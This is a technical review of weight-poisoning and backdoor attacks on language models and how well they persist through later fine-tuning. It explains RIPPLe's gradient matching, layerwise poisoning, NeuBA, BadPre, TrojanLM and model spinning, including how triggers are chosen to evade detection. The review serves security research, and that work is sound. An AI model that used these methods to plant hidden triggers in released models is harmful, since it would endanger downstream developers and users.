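# Weight poisoning of large generative language models before instruction tuning

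## How a poisoned base model reaches a user

Weight poisoning is an attack on machine-learning models that pass from one developer to another. The attacker alters a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, to add a backdoor. The backdoor makes the model produce a hidden behaviour, called the target behaviour, only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger may be a rare word, a style of writing or a comment in code. The attacker releases the altered model, someone else downloads it and trains it further, and people use the result without ever dealing with the attacker. The attack works only if the backdoor survives this further training, which the attacker does not run or see.

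Researchers first built such methods for encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. An encoder reads a whole text and turns it into a list of numbers, which a small classifier then maps to a label such as "spam". A decoder model such as Llama writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. The target behaviour is usually a wrong label in an encoder, but in a decoder it can be any text the model can write, such as gibberish or a command that sends a programmer's passwords to a stranger.

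### From pretraining to deployment

A decoder's life begins with pretraining, in which a developer trains it to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, write the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{t-1}, \dots, x_1; \theta),$$

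where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $x_t$ for the token at position $t$. The outcome is a base model. It continues a document fluently but follows instructions poorly, so few people use one as it is. Its developer may release the weights on a public site, and anyone who downloads them can carry on training.

The next developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example inputs $x$ and desired outputs $y$. Instruction tuning is SFT in which the inputs are instructions and the outputs are good answers. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of such pairs the loss is

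$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token. This is the pretraining loss again, except that the sum runs over the tokens of the answer only.

The next stage, preference training, uses judgements of which of two answers is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on these judgements. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which discourages the model from drifting far from that copy. In the older method, the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the judgements. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring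 answers more likely while limiting the size of each update.

Developers who want a model to carry out tasks, such as repairing software, often add task reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing them. With the common GRPO algorithm, the model attempts the same task several times, and training favours the attempts that score above the group's average. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) gave an attempt a reward of 1 if it resolved a software issue, a partial score if it produced a patch resembling the correct one, and 0 if it produced no patch.

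Separate from all this is the choice of which weights to update. Full fine-tuning changes every one. LoRA, the commonest parameter-efficient method, freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r = 16$, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in $W$. Anything an attacker put into $W$ stays there because $W$ is frozen, though the correction can still change what the model does.

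When training data contains neither the trigger nor the target behaviour (clean training), none of these losses directly penalises the backdoor. SFT examples don't include the trigger, and in reinforcement learning, without the trigger in its prompts, the model is unlikely to produce the target behaviour and receive a low reward for it. If clean training weakens a backdoor, it does so as a side effect of other changes to the weights, and only experiments can show how large this effect is.

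An attacker can poison the model at three points on this route: in the pretraining text, in the model file before its release, or in the copies that circulate afterwards. Someone else does the later training, and the attacker acts again only to get the trigger to the deployed model. With a chatbot, the attacker can type the trigger. For a software agent, Zhan and colleagues assume that the attacker can place it in material the agent will read, such as a file in a code repository.

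### Composer 2: one product, two developers

Companies commonly build on weights from another company. In March 2026 the company Cursor described how it made Composer 2, the coding model in its programming tool. According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the team compared three openly available models, GLM-5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. The team tested each model's coding knowledge, its ability to keep track of a file through many edits, and how well it predicted Cursor's own code, and also considered how efficiently it would run. The team then continued pretraining the chosen model on data that was mostly code, added a short SFT phase, and finished with large-scale reinforcement learning that updated all the weights.

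Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its "base model", but in the sense of this report it is not one. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind it, had already put it through SFT and reinforcement learning, and the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) announces the release of the post-trained checkpoint. The European Open Source AI Index, in its entry *Kimi K2.5*, found no public weights from before that stage. The difference matters for persistence. A backdoor planted in the true base model would have had to outlast Moonshot's post-training and then Cursor's, whereas one planted in the released file would have faced only Cursor's. Zhan and colleagues also begin with models that have already had instruction tuning, so their results bear on the second, easier case. (The example illustrates a route. It is no accusation against Kimi K2.5.)

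Users could not easily tell whose weights they were running. The Indian Express reported in *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) that Cursor's launch post for Composer 2 did not mention Kimi, its base model, and that users worked out the connection themselves. A co-founder called the omission a mistake. A vice president said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base.

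That share is a poor guide to how much of the inherited model remains. During reinforcement learning, Cursor sent each step's weight changes to the servers running the model. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* puts the compressed size of each step's changes at a few gigabytes, because the individual updates were small. A full copy of a trillion weights at one byte each would take about a thousand gigabytes. Many small steps can add up, but a long and expensive run may still change the weights less than its cost suggests.

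Cursor used the same Kimi checkpoint for Composer 2.5 in May 2026. SpaceX bought the company that August, and the tool has since become Grok Build (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Academic groups also build on other developers' models. Zhan and colleagues cite WebRL, which turned Meta's Llama models into web-browsing agents through SFT and reinforcement learning.

### How researchers measure a backdoor

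The central measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. In the notation of Zhan and colleagues, with $x_\delta$ for an input $x$ that contains the trigger $\delta$, and $a^*$ for the target behaviour,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x_\delta) = a^*]\big], \qquad \mathrm{FTR}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}[\pi(x) = a^*]\big].$$

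The bracket $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so each formula is a proportion. FTR is the false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs on which the same behaviour appears. ASR has to be read alongside FTR because a model that misbehaves on every input scores 100% on both, and anyone who tries it will notice within minutes. An attacker wants a high ASR, an FTR near zero, and normal performance on ordinary tasks, which researchers measure separately with a standard benchmark.

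Persistence is the degree to which a backdoor survives later clean training. Suppose a model shows the target behaviour on 100 of 100 triggered prompts at release and on 20 of them after instruction tuning. Its ASR has fallen from 100% to 20%, so its persistence, measured as the ratio of the later ASR to the earlier, is 20%. Zhan and colleagues measured this same fall in a 7-billion-parameter model after 3,000 SFT updates. A second model that starts at 40% and also ends at 20% has a persistence of 50%, although its users face the same risk. It therefore helps to have both the ratio, which shows how much of the backdoor's effect training removed, and the final ASR, which shows how much is left. Zhan and colleagues define persistence by the ASR after each stage and do not use a ratio.

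Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) use a looser definition in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They call an attack persistent if it still has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO compared with an unpoisoned model, so even a small remaining effect counts. For most of their attacks, the ratio of the effect after this training to the effect before it can't be calculated, because the attacks target conversations and a base model does not converse well enough to be scored.

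The definition of success behind an ASR also varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues label a reply gibberish when a second language model assigns it a low enough probability, while Zhan and colleagues look for one particular command. Samples are also often small, so a change of one or two points between stages means very little. With 100 test inputs, an observed ASR of 20% is compatible with a true rate between roughly 13% and 29%, and an observed FTR of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

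### Three ways in

The attacker who needs the least access writes text and waits for a developer to collect it. Zhang and colleagues model an attacker who can supply up to 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture and can't control when the documents appear during training or what happens after pretraining. That share of the data is large but perhaps feasible. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker with good timing could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia just before the site takes the snapshots that end up in training sets. In this kind of attack, the company that trains and releases the model is honest and is also a victim.

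An attacker can poison a finished model by training it further. The attacker needs a copy of the weights, hardware to train the model, and a way to get others to adopt the result, either as the original supplier or by publishing a modified copy. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with 2,345 pairs of examples. In each pair, one example contained the trigger and the malicious response, and the other contained the same context without the trigger and the normal response. Training on these pairs teaches the model to behave normally until the trigger appears. They assume the attacker knows what kind of task the next developer plans and what software will surround the model, but never sees the developer's training data.

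Direct editing also requires the weights and a way to distribute them. The attacker calculates a change to a few chosen weight matrices and writes it into the file instead of doing an ordinary training run, which usually takes much more data and computing.

All three routes produce a poisoned base model if the attacker acts before instruction tuning. The first is data poisoning, and the other two are weight poisoning. Zhao and colleagues instead classify attacks by how much fine-tuning they involve. One of their classes covers attacks that work through the prompt alone. These attacks don't change the weights, so they don't carry over to a developer who later builds on the model.

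Experiments on poisoned pretraining data still count as evidence about persistence, because the next developer applies the same losses to the base model however the backdoor got there. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, poisoned them during pretraining, and then ran SFT and DPO on clean data. This directly tests whether ordinary post-training removes a planted behaviour, and it starts from base models in the strict sense, unlike much of the work on agents.

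Such experiments are much weaker evidence of what a determined owner of the weights could achieve. The owner can measure the ASR before release, strengthen a weak backdoor, simulate the training that a customer is likely to run, and keep the version that survives it best. An attacker who can only write web pages gets one attempt, diluted by the rest of the training set, and cannot inspect the result. When Zhan and colleagues refined their 7-billion-parameter model in a similar way, its ASR after the developer's SFT was 74%, compared with 20% without the refinement. So even if a backdoor from poisoned data disappears during instruction tuning, an attacker who holds the weights may still succeed with the same target behaviour.

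However, a behaviour that a model picked up over the whole of pretraining may be stored differently in the weights from one added in a short run at the end, and might be harder to remove. *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, planted backdoors by fine-tuning and then tried to remove them with safety training. In a related objection to that study, Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access to the model between pretraining and safety tuning. Their doubt is reasonable for an attacker who can only post text on the web, but a supplier of weights already has that access.

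## Methods built for BERT-sized encoders and what a decoder changes

In 2020 and 2021 several groups found ways to plant a backdoor in BERT that survives a user's fine-tuning. They mostly attacked a version with 12 layers and 110 million parameters. The user downloads this model, adds a small classifier on top and trains both on labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. The attacker wants the finished classifier to label any review containing a trigger word as positive.

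Fine-tuning overwrites the attacker's backdoor because the weights that link the trigger to the label also serve the user's task, and the user's training adjusts them to suit that task. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. To get around it, an attacker has to guess which parts of the model the user's training will leave unchanged, or in which direction it will move the rest.

### Anticipating the user's gradient

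Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, wrote the attacker's problem as

$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big).$$

The poisoning loss $\mathcal{L}_P$ is low when triggered inputs get the target label, and $\mathrm{FT}$ stands for the user's whole fine-tuning run. The attacker wants weights that misbehave after this run, whatever they do before it. An exact solution would mean repeating the fine-tuning for every candidate set of weights, so Kurita and colleagues looked at a single step of it. If the user's loss is $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ and the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is $\eta$, the step changes the poisoning loss by

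$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta - \eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}) - \mathcal{L}_P(\theta) = -\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT} + O(\eta^2).$$

The inner product of the two gradients decides the outcome. If it is positive, the user's own step makes the backdoor stronger. If it is negative, the step wears the backdoor away. Their method, RIPPLe, therefore adds a penalty for disagreement between the gradients:

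$$\mathcal{L}_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\nabla\mathcal{L}_P^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}\big).$$

The penalty is zero while the gradients agree and grows as they conflict, and $\lambda$ scales it. An attacker who lacks the user's data computes $\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ on a substitute dataset, such as reviews from a different website.

Kurita and colleagues combined this with a change to the trigger's embedding, the vector that represents it at the model's input. Before the poisoning began, they averaged the embeddings of ten words typical of the target class and replaced a rare trigger word's embedding with that average. For positive reviews, typical words would be ones like "great" and "amazing", so the trigger's embedding would resemble that of a strongly positive word. The user's fine-tuning barely changes this embedding, because the trigger hardly occurs in the data.

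The measure of success was the label flip rate, which is the ASR computed only on inputs from outside the target class. On short film-review sentences from SST-2, with longer IMDb reviews as the stand-in dataset, plain training on poisoned examples flipped 14.5% and RIPPLe flipped 99.8%. This is the paper's most favorable comparison for RIPPLe. With Yelp or Amazon reviews as the stand-in, plain training on poisoned examples also reached 100%.

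The user's fine-tuning settings mattered more. With a higher learning rate and smaller batches, RIPPLe fell to 29.6% with the IMDb stand-in. It did worse than plain poisoning with the other two, Yelp (14.3% against 25.5%) and Amazon (10.3% against 14.7%). Adding the embedding replacement brought all three to between 50% and 56%. Replacement alone gave 30% to 33%, so much of the resilience under these settings came from a vector that the user's training barely changed.

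The derivation suggests why the gradient penalty is fragile. It describes one small step from the released weights, whereas three passes over the 67,000 SST-2 training sentences in batches of 32 take about 6,300 steps. Over those steps the weights and both gradients change, and a high learning rate makes them change faster. P-Trojan, a later method for large decoders, still uses the same idea, matching the backdoor's gradient to that of the user's training.

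Spam detection was harder to attack. Even with the user's exact dataset, the combined method flipped only 57.8% of spam emails, and RIPPLe without the embedding replacement flipped 0.4%. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains clear signals of its own, like repeated offers of quick money, that are hard for a trigger to outweigh.

### Poisoning the lower layers

Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, started from the common view that fine-tuning a deep network mostly changes the upper layers, those nearest the output. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the top layer's output, so it also mostly changes the upper layers, whose weights the user's fine-tuning then alters.

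Their remedy is to compute a loss at every layer. BERT puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of each input, and a classifier normally reads only that token's final vector. Li and colleagues instead passed the [CLS] vector from every layer through one shared classifier. At each layer, the model is trained to predict the target label when the trigger is present and the correct label when it is absent, and the total loss is the sum over layers. The lower layers therefore have to recognise the trigger themselves.

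When the user fine-tuned at 0.00002, the learning rate used for the poisoning, the backdoors from every method compared survived. The flip rates for plain poisoning and RIPPLe dropped below 50% once the user's learning rate reached 0.00007. At 0.0001, the layerwise version still flipped 56.5% of SST-2 sentences, compared with 18.0% for RIPPLe and 12.0% for plain poisoning. (An unpoisoned model flips 8.9% by ordinary error, and this RIPPLe lacked the embedding replacement.) Users of BERT normally choose rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, so the layerwise version's advantage is largest at rates few of them use. Its accuracy on clean sentences was 89.5%, three points below the unpoisoned model.

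Longer inputs weakened the attack further. When the attacker had prepared on SST-2, one trigger flipped 15% of IMDb reviews, which average 230 words, and ten triggers flipped 55.7%.

Li and colleagues also made the trigger harder to find by requiring two particular tokens to appear together. They added a loss term that keeps the label correct when only one is present. A defender can find a single-token trigger by checking whether each token in the vocabulary flips labels on its own. This takes about 30,000 tests for BERT, while checking every pair takes about 450 million. The pair flipped 54.5% of SST-2 sentences, nearly as many as a single token. In spam detection it did better than a single token. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the model had to learn a connection between the two words that fine-tuning does not easily undo.

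They checked their account of the layers by reading a prediction from each layer of the fine-tuned model. The trigger still flipped labels in the lower layers, and its effect faded only in the top few. In a model poisoned with RIPPLe, triggered and clean texts differed little in the lower layers, which is consistent with a backdoor in the higher layers. These results show what the layers compute, so they are only indirect evidence of how far the weights moved, and they come from one 12-layer encoder fine-tuned on one dataset.

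### Tying the trigger to a vector

RIPPLe and layerwise poisoning require the attacker to know the user's task, at least roughly. Someone who uploads a general-purpose encoder can't know whether it will be used to sort spam or grade essays. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) calls attacks without this requirement task-agnostic. They target the encoder's output vector, since any classifier built on the encoder takes that vector as input.

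Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, named their version NeuBA. Write $f$ for the encoder, $g$ for the classifier that the user will add, and $x^*$ for a triggered input. The attacker continues BERT's usual pretraining and adds a second loss that pulls $f(x^*)$ towards a preset vector $v$, whatever the rest of the text contains. If fine-tuning leaves that link intact, then

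$$g\big(f(x^*)\big) \approx g(v),$$

and the classifier gives every triggered input the same label. The attacker doesn't know which label, because the user starts $g$ from random numbers. NeuBA therefore plants six triggers with vectors far apart, and the attacker tries them on the finished product to see what each one does.

On SST-2 with BERT, NeuBA's attack success rate with the best trigger for each label was 100% for the positive label and 93% for the negative. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, tested the published NeuBA model and found an average of 31.0% across all six triggers, although one trigger reached 98.7%. An attacker who can test triggers on the deployed system can use the best one, but an attacker with a single attempt should expect a result nearer the average.

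Shen and colleagues' own method averaged 78.3% in the same comparison. It uses a frozen copy of the clean encoder as a reference. On clean text, training keeps every token's output vector close to the reference. On triggered text, it does the same for every token except the one under attack, usually [CLS], whose vector it pulls towards the preset vector. *LMSanitator* (2023), a paper on defences, reduces the whole family to an effectiveness loss, which measures the distance to the preset vector, and a utility loss, which keeps clean behaviour normal.

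The choice of vectors follows from how a linear classifier scores them. A vector $v$ gets the score $Wv + b$ and $-v$ gets $-Wv + b$, which tends to favour the opposite label when $b$ is small. To extend this to several labels, Shen and colleagues placed eight preset vectors at the corners of a cube. On average, the eight triggers reached 95% of the labels in a four-topic news dataset and 68% in a nine-class dataset. *UOR* (2023), which proposes a later method, argues that fixed vectors do not suit every pretrained model.

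They also varied the amount of clean data. The backdoor survived when the user had few examples, but most triggers weakened at 128,000 examples and the attack failed at 512,000. Repeating one small dataset 25 times weakened the backdoor much less, which they attributed to the lack of new information once the model has converged. They considered the threat realistic because most public classification datasets have fewer than 100,000 examples. Instruction-tuning datasets often have hundreds of thousands, so an encoder result that depends on the victim having little data gives an attacker little reason to expect a backdoor to survive instruction tuning.

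*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) drops the preset vector. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and BadPre replaces the correct word with a random one whenever the trigger is present. The encoder learns to produce misleading vectors for triggered text, which hurts performance on any task that uses those vectors. The attacker cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. With a trigger in the input, accuracy on SST-2 was 51.3%, against 92.2% for a clean model. SST-2 has two labels, so random guessing would score about 50%. When the correct word was replaced with its antonym instead, accuracy stayed at 92.3%. Chen and colleagues suggest that antonyms occur in the same contexts as the original words, so the resulting vectors are still useful.

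### What changes in a decoder

These methods rely on assumptions that fit turning BERT into a classifier. Instruction tuning a decoder breaks some of them, but others hold better than one might expect.

**A new classifier.** A decoder comes with its output layer, and instruction tuning keeps it. At each position $t$ the model computes a vector $h_t$ and turns it into probabilities for the next token,

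$$P_t = \mathrm{softmax}(U h_t),$$

where the matrix $U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. An attacker can read off what any preset vector would produce, so the problem of the unknown label disappears. The trouble is that one preset vector produces one set of probabilities. If the trigger forced the same $v$ at every position and the model always picked the likeliest token, it would repeat a single token until it ran out of room.

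A planted answer of 50 tokens generally needs a different vector at each step, and each vector has to depend on what the model has written so far. Training a model to produce these vectors amounts to ordinary SFT on triggered examples. Preset vectors made sense for encoders because the attacker had no output layer to train against, but a decoder already has one. Preset vectors remain a plausible threat when a developer attaches a new head to a decoder, which is common when building a classifier or the reward model for preference training.

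BadPre is easier to adapt to a decoder. The attacker trains the decoder to output random tokens after the trigger, which requires neither a label nor a new layer. Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted roughly this kind of gibberish behaviour through pretraining data. As in BERT, the attacker can ruin an answer but can't choose its content.

**A single summary token.** A classifier built on BERT usually relies only on the vector at the [CLS] token to classify a text. The nearest equivalent in a chat model is the last token of the prompt. This token is always the same because developers wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that shows who is speaking. An attacker who controls the final vector at that position determines the first token of the answer, but influences the rest only through that first token, because later tokens get their own vectors, computed from the whole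 prompt.

The reliance on a summary token is the easiest assumption to relax, even in encoders. Shen and colleagues also attacked named-entity recognition, in which the model labels every token as, say, a person or a place. When the trigger was present, accuracy on the names fell from 98.5% to zero, mostly because the model stopped recognising them as names. The attack controlled many positions at once, but it produced the same vector, and so the same kind of label, at each one. Controlling a generated sentence would require different outputs at different positions.

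Templates are a separate difficulty because someone who poisons a base model may not know which one the next developer will use. The template's markers may also be tokens that the model has hardly seen. The trigger therefore has to work inside a template that was absent from the attacker's training. An attacker could train with several plausible templates, a step that RIPPLe and other methods of its time did not need.

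**A rare trigger.** Part of this assumption carries over well. In SFT, the gradient for the output row $u_w$ of a token $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}}{\partial u_w} = \sum_t \big(P_t(w) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = w]\big)\,h_t,$$

for one example, where $y_t$ is the correct next token. If $w$ never occurs in the data, the gradient is tiny but not zero, because the model always gives $w$ some probability. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both its input embeddings and its output layer, so clean training does move the embedding of an absent trigger a little. Larger Llama models keep the two matrices separate. There, the input embedding of an absent token gets no gradient at all, and an edit to it would stay put apart from any weight decay, a routine shrinking of all weights.

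The vector survives, but its usefulness depends on the layers that process it, which do change. Embedding replacement also needs words that represent the target behaviour. A handful of positive adjectives can represent a positive label, but it is hard to think of ten words whose average embedding would represent "insert this command into the program".

Studies disagree on whether triggers must be rare. NeuBA's attack success rate on spam fell below 20% when its triggers occurred in the fine-tuning data. But Shen and colleagues found that one of the most common words in English, which appeared 40,124 times in the user's data, still flipped labels after fewer than two insertions on average. Words relevant to the user's task worked less well, and one negative adjective needed nearly 15 insertions. Relevance to the task may therefore matter more than frequency. Instruction tuning covers code,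 arithmetic, translation and conversation, so more words are relevant to at least one task, and an attacker has fewer irrelevant words to choose from.

RIPPLe assumes a known task, because it requires an estimate of the user's gradient. For instruction tuning this looks feasible, since the loss is standard and developers have published many of the datasets. But RIPPLe averages over the attacker's stand-in data, which can hide a conflict with part of that data. Suppose the data is half conversation and half code, and the inner product between the poisoning gradient and the user's is $+3$ on conversation and $-1$ on code. The average is $+1$, so the penalty is zero, and the objective does nothing to protect the backdoor from a developer who trains only on code, whose steps will wear it away. A calculation about the first step of SFT is even less informative about preference training and reinforcement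 learning, which come later, use other losses and start from other weights.

Li and colleagues relied on a pattern in BERT, where fine-tuning barely changes the lower layers. Some of the change in the upper layers may come from the new classifier, which starts with random weights and so sends large, fairly arbitrary corrections into the layers below it. A decoder's output layer is already trained when instruction tuning begins, so the pattern might be weaker in decoders, or might hold for other reasons. Experiments on BERT can't settle this, and the changes would have to be measured layer by layer in decoders.

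A natural way to adapt their loss to a decoder is to apply $U$ to the vectors of every layer and train each layer to predict the attacker's next token. But a lower layer would then have to choose among tens of thousands of tokens, rather than BERT's two labels, and still pass useful information to the layers above. The layerwise attack already lowered BERT's accuracy by three points, so the damage to a decoder could well be larger and easier for a buyer to notice.

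### Tests on models that write text

Researchers have tested some of these attacks on models that can generate text, but only used the models as classifiers. XLNet predicts tokens one after another, and BART is an encoder-decoder, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output. Shen and colleagues attacked both models. With a classifier added to each and fine-tuning on Amazon reviews, one or two trigger insertions were enough to flip a label. Kurita and colleagues also tested XLNet as a classifier, on SST-2, and found the same pattern as with BERT. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) extends such classification tests to LLaMA with partial tuning.

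Classification experiments on a decoder show that a large model can carry a trigger through fine-tuning, but they are much weaker evidence about written answers. A classifier makes one decision, whereas a planted answer might have 100 tokens. If the model gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently, the whole answer appears 37% of the time. Real tokens are not independent, and the true figure may be far higher because a model that has begun a memorised passage tends to continue it. Still, fine-tuning damage that would barely change a label flip rate could spoil an exact command.

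Long outputs are not hard to plant. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), models fine-tuned on poisoned data reproduced a fixed cryptographic key of up to 100 characters in full when the trigger appeared, and no part of it otherwise. But the attack poisons the last round of training, so the result does not show whether a planted output would survive later training.

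Two early papers did attack open-ended generation, each with its own method. In *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) poisoned GPT-2 to complete triggered prompts with toxic language. Their trigger was a logical combination of ordinary words, such as two words that both had to be present. Training on sentences with both words was not enough, because either word alone then often set off the behaviour. They therefore added sentences containing just one of the words, paired with normal outputs, a fix that Li and colleagues later used in BERT. They also generated fluent sentences to hold the trigger words, so that the model would respond to them in natural text.

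TrojanLM replaces the target label with a score between 0 and 1 for how strongly an output shows the property the attacker wants, such as toxicity. This makes success easier to define for free text, and also easier to achieve, since any toxic sentence counts. The attacker doesn't know how the user will tune the model but has a small sample of the user's data, around 2.5%, or of similar data. That assumption is reasonable for a system with one purpose, but less so for a base model that its next developer will train on hundreds of tasks.

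Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021), in *Spinning Language Models*, explained why a fixed target suits generation badly. An attacker who wants flattering summaries of every article about a politician can't specify the summary in advance, because it has to fit the article. In their attack, which they call "model spinning", the output should be a good summary that also passes a second test, such as positive sentiment, whenever the trigger name appears. This is impossible in classification, because any output that differs from the correct label is wrong.

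The training needs a second model, $\phi$, that scores sentiment. The obstacle is that $\phi$ reads words, whereas the summariser produces probabilities over words, and gradients can't pass through the act of picking one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoid the choice. At each position they average the embeddings of all the words in $\phi$'s vocabulary, weighted by the summariser's probabilities:

$$e_t = \sum_w P_t(w)\, E_\phi(w),$$

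where $E_\phi(w)$ is $\phi$'s embedding of the word $w$. They feed these blends, which they call pseudo-words, to $\phi$ and train the summariser to get the score the attacker wants. The whole distribution shifts towards favourable wording, and the model remains free to choose words that suit the article.

Spinning raised the score on the attacker's test by 20% to 30% across text generation, summarisation and translation, with little loss on standard quality measures. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also report that poisoning a base model passes the spin to downstream models trained from it. This result comes closest, among work from this period, to showing persistence in free text. However, the downstream training was for a particular task, and a shift in tone can partly survive training in a way that an exact command cannot.

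None of the papers on RIPPLe, layerwise poisoning, NeuBA, Shen and colleagues' attack or BadPre tests a model that writes free text or puts a poisoned model through instruction tuning. TrojanLM and model spinning cover free text but predate today's chat models. Later attacks on decoders plant their backdoors by other means, such as BadEdit's direct weight edits, so their results can't replace the missing tests.

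| Method | What it assumes about the user | Does this hold for an instruction-tuned decoder? | What its developers tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe (Kurita and colleagues) | A stand-in dataset predicts the user's gradient | Partly: stand-ins are available, but averages hide conflicts between tasks | BERT and XLNet as classifiers; no free text |
| Embedding replacement (Kurita and colleagues) | The trigger is rare, and typical words exist for the target label | The embedding may survive; many target behaviours have no typical words | BERT and XLNet as classifiers; no free text |
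| Layerwise poisoning (Li and colleagues) | Known task, [CLS] token, lower layers barely move | Unsettled: the evidence on layers comes from BERT | BERT as a classifier; no free text |
| NeuBA (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues) | New classifier, one output vector, rare trigger | No for written answers; plausible if the developer adds a new head | BERT, RoBERTa and image classifiers; no free text |
| Preset vectors with a reference model (Shen and colleagues) | New classifier, limited clean data | No for written answers; plausible if the developer adds a new head | Six model types as classifiers, including BART and XLNet; entity labelling with BERT; no free text |
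| BadPre (Chen and colleagues) | Fine-tuning does not repair the damaged vectors | Plausible, but only for spoiling answers | BERT on ten tasks, including question answering; no free text |
| TrojanLM (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) | The attacker has a sample of data like the user's | Partly: harder when the user trains on many tasks | GPT-2 writing free text; no instruction tuning |
| Model spinning (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov) | Later training preserves a shift in tone | Plausible, for behaviours that another model can score | Text generation, summarisation and translation; no chat model |

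## Matching the backdoor's gradient to the user's training

With RIPPLe, the attacker adjusted BERT's weights so that the user's training would reinforce the backdoor. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to decoders in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their method, P-Trojan, searches for a trigger that suits the user's training. Both methods use the same approximation of how one step of clean training affects a backdoor.

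### The effect of one clean update

Let $\mathcal{L}_b$ be the backdoor loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the attacker's answer to a triggered prompt. Let $\mathcal{L}_c$ be the loss on the user's clean data, and let $g_b$ and $g_c$ be the gradients of the two losses at the released weights $\theta$. As in RIPPLe's derivation, one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the backdoor loss by about $-\eta\, g_b^{\top} g_c$. Written with the angle $\varphi$ between the gradients, and with the next term of the expansion included, the change is

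$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_b \approx -\eta\,\|g_b\|\,\|g_c\|\cos\varphi + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_c^{\top} H_b\, g_c,$$

where $H_b$ holds the second derivatives of the backdoor loss, which describe its curvature. The first-order formula keeps only the first term.

Suppose both gradients have length 5 and the step size is 0.01, so the change is $-0.25\cos\varphi$. Before the step, the backdoor loss is 0.50 and the attacker's answer has a 61% probability.

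| Cosine | Change in backdoor loss | Loss after the step | Probability of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 58% |
| 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.45 | 64% |
| 0.6 | −0.15 | 0.35 | 70% |

With a cosine of 0.6, the loss can't keep falling at this rate. Four such steps would take it from 0.50 to −0.10, which would require a probability above 1. In practice, $g_b$ shrinks as the backdoor gets stronger.

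The inner product is, however, related to ordinary forgetting. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on questions the models had answered wrongly, then checked which previously correct answers the models lost. Among the questions with a negative inner product, the models lost more answers in the third with the strongest conflict than in the third with the weakest, in all 20 combinations of model and question set. Qwen2.5-7B lost 36.0% and 0.9% respectively on the MMLU exam questions, but in one combination the two rates were almost equal (12.6% and 11.1%).

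Yang and colleagues also froze every parameter whose contribution to the inner product was negative and trained only the rest. On the same model and exam, forgetting fell from 17.5% to zero. This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, but it required control over the updates themselves, and an attacker controls only the starting weights.

### How P-Trojan chooses its trigger

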